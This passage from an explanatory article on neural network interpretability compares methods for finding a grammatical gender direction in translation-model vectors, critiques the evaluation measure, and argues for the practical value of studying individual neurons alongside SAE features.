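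The researchers compared three ways to find the direction. The simplest subtracts the mean vector of feminine nouns from that of masculine ones, much as Probeless does for each neuron. The other two, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and a linear support vector machine (SVM), fit a direction to separate the two groups. After removing the direction from the vectors, the researchers measured how much the gap between masculine and feminine nouns shrank, and how much of the difference remained in 100 pairs of occupation nouns per language, such as "actor" and "actriz".

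| Method | Reduction for nouns | Preservation for occupations | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| Linear SVM | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| LDA | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

Xiao and Li conclude that the difference of means captures grammatical gender best, but the measure seems to favour this method. If the gap is a difference between group means, removing the direction between those means eliminates it almost by definition, leaving only a small remainder on new nouns. The result doesn't show that the other information about gender is gone. Training a new probe on the changed vectors would test that more directly.

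The paper also reports that templates give the purest gender direction. Templates led to a larger reduction for nouns than natural sentences did in all six combinations of language and model, but natural sentences had a better combined score in three of the six when the researchers weighted all nouns equally. The templates also include articles that agree with the noun, so the direction may partly represent the presence of "la" or "el" nearby, a clue that an English-Spanish encoder doesn't have.

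The study didn't change any model's output, so it doesn't show whether a model uses the direction to choose articles or adjectives. To test this in a translation model, researchers could remove the direction from the encoder's vectors for nouns that name things and count how often the Spanish article becomes wrong, while checking that "actor" and "actriz" stay distinct.

### The case for studying neurons

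Neurons still have practical advantages over SAE features. They are available once the network is trained, whereas an SAE is another network with its own size, training data and errors. Researchers with the same translation model can all examine neuron 269, but SAEs trained on that model may divide its vectors into different features. An SAE that accounts for 80% to 90% of the variance also misses the remaining 10% to 20%, which might include a weak signal for gender.

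Changing a neuron is also simple, since it only requires overwriting one number. Bau's team changed a tense neuron without any model beyond the translator, and the later shift interventions needed only the mean activations for each label. A difference of means between whole vectors is nearly as easy to compute and doesn't depend on the choice of axes, so it is a natural comparison for any neuron ranking.

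Durrani and colleagues also point to uses for neuron rankings that don't require each neuron to have one meaning, such as choosing a small set of inputs for a classifier. They add neurons from the top of a ranking, 1% at a time, until a new classifier trained on them comes within one percentage point of the accuracy it gets from all neurons. They found that XLNet uses more separate groups of neurons for different linguistic properties, while BERT spreads them more widely. Whether neurons are useful units may therefore vary between Transformers, and results from one language model can't establish whether they are useful units in a translation model.

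In a Transformer translator, the intermediate values of the feed-forward blocks are the most promising place to look for grammatical neurons, because the activation function is applied to each value separately. A study could rank these neurons for tense, number and gender, change the top ones, and compare how the translation changes with the effect of an equally large shift along the difference of means. If changing a few neurons altered the verb's tense as reliably as the shift did, with less damage to the rest of the translation, those neurons would be useful targets even if they also responded to something else.
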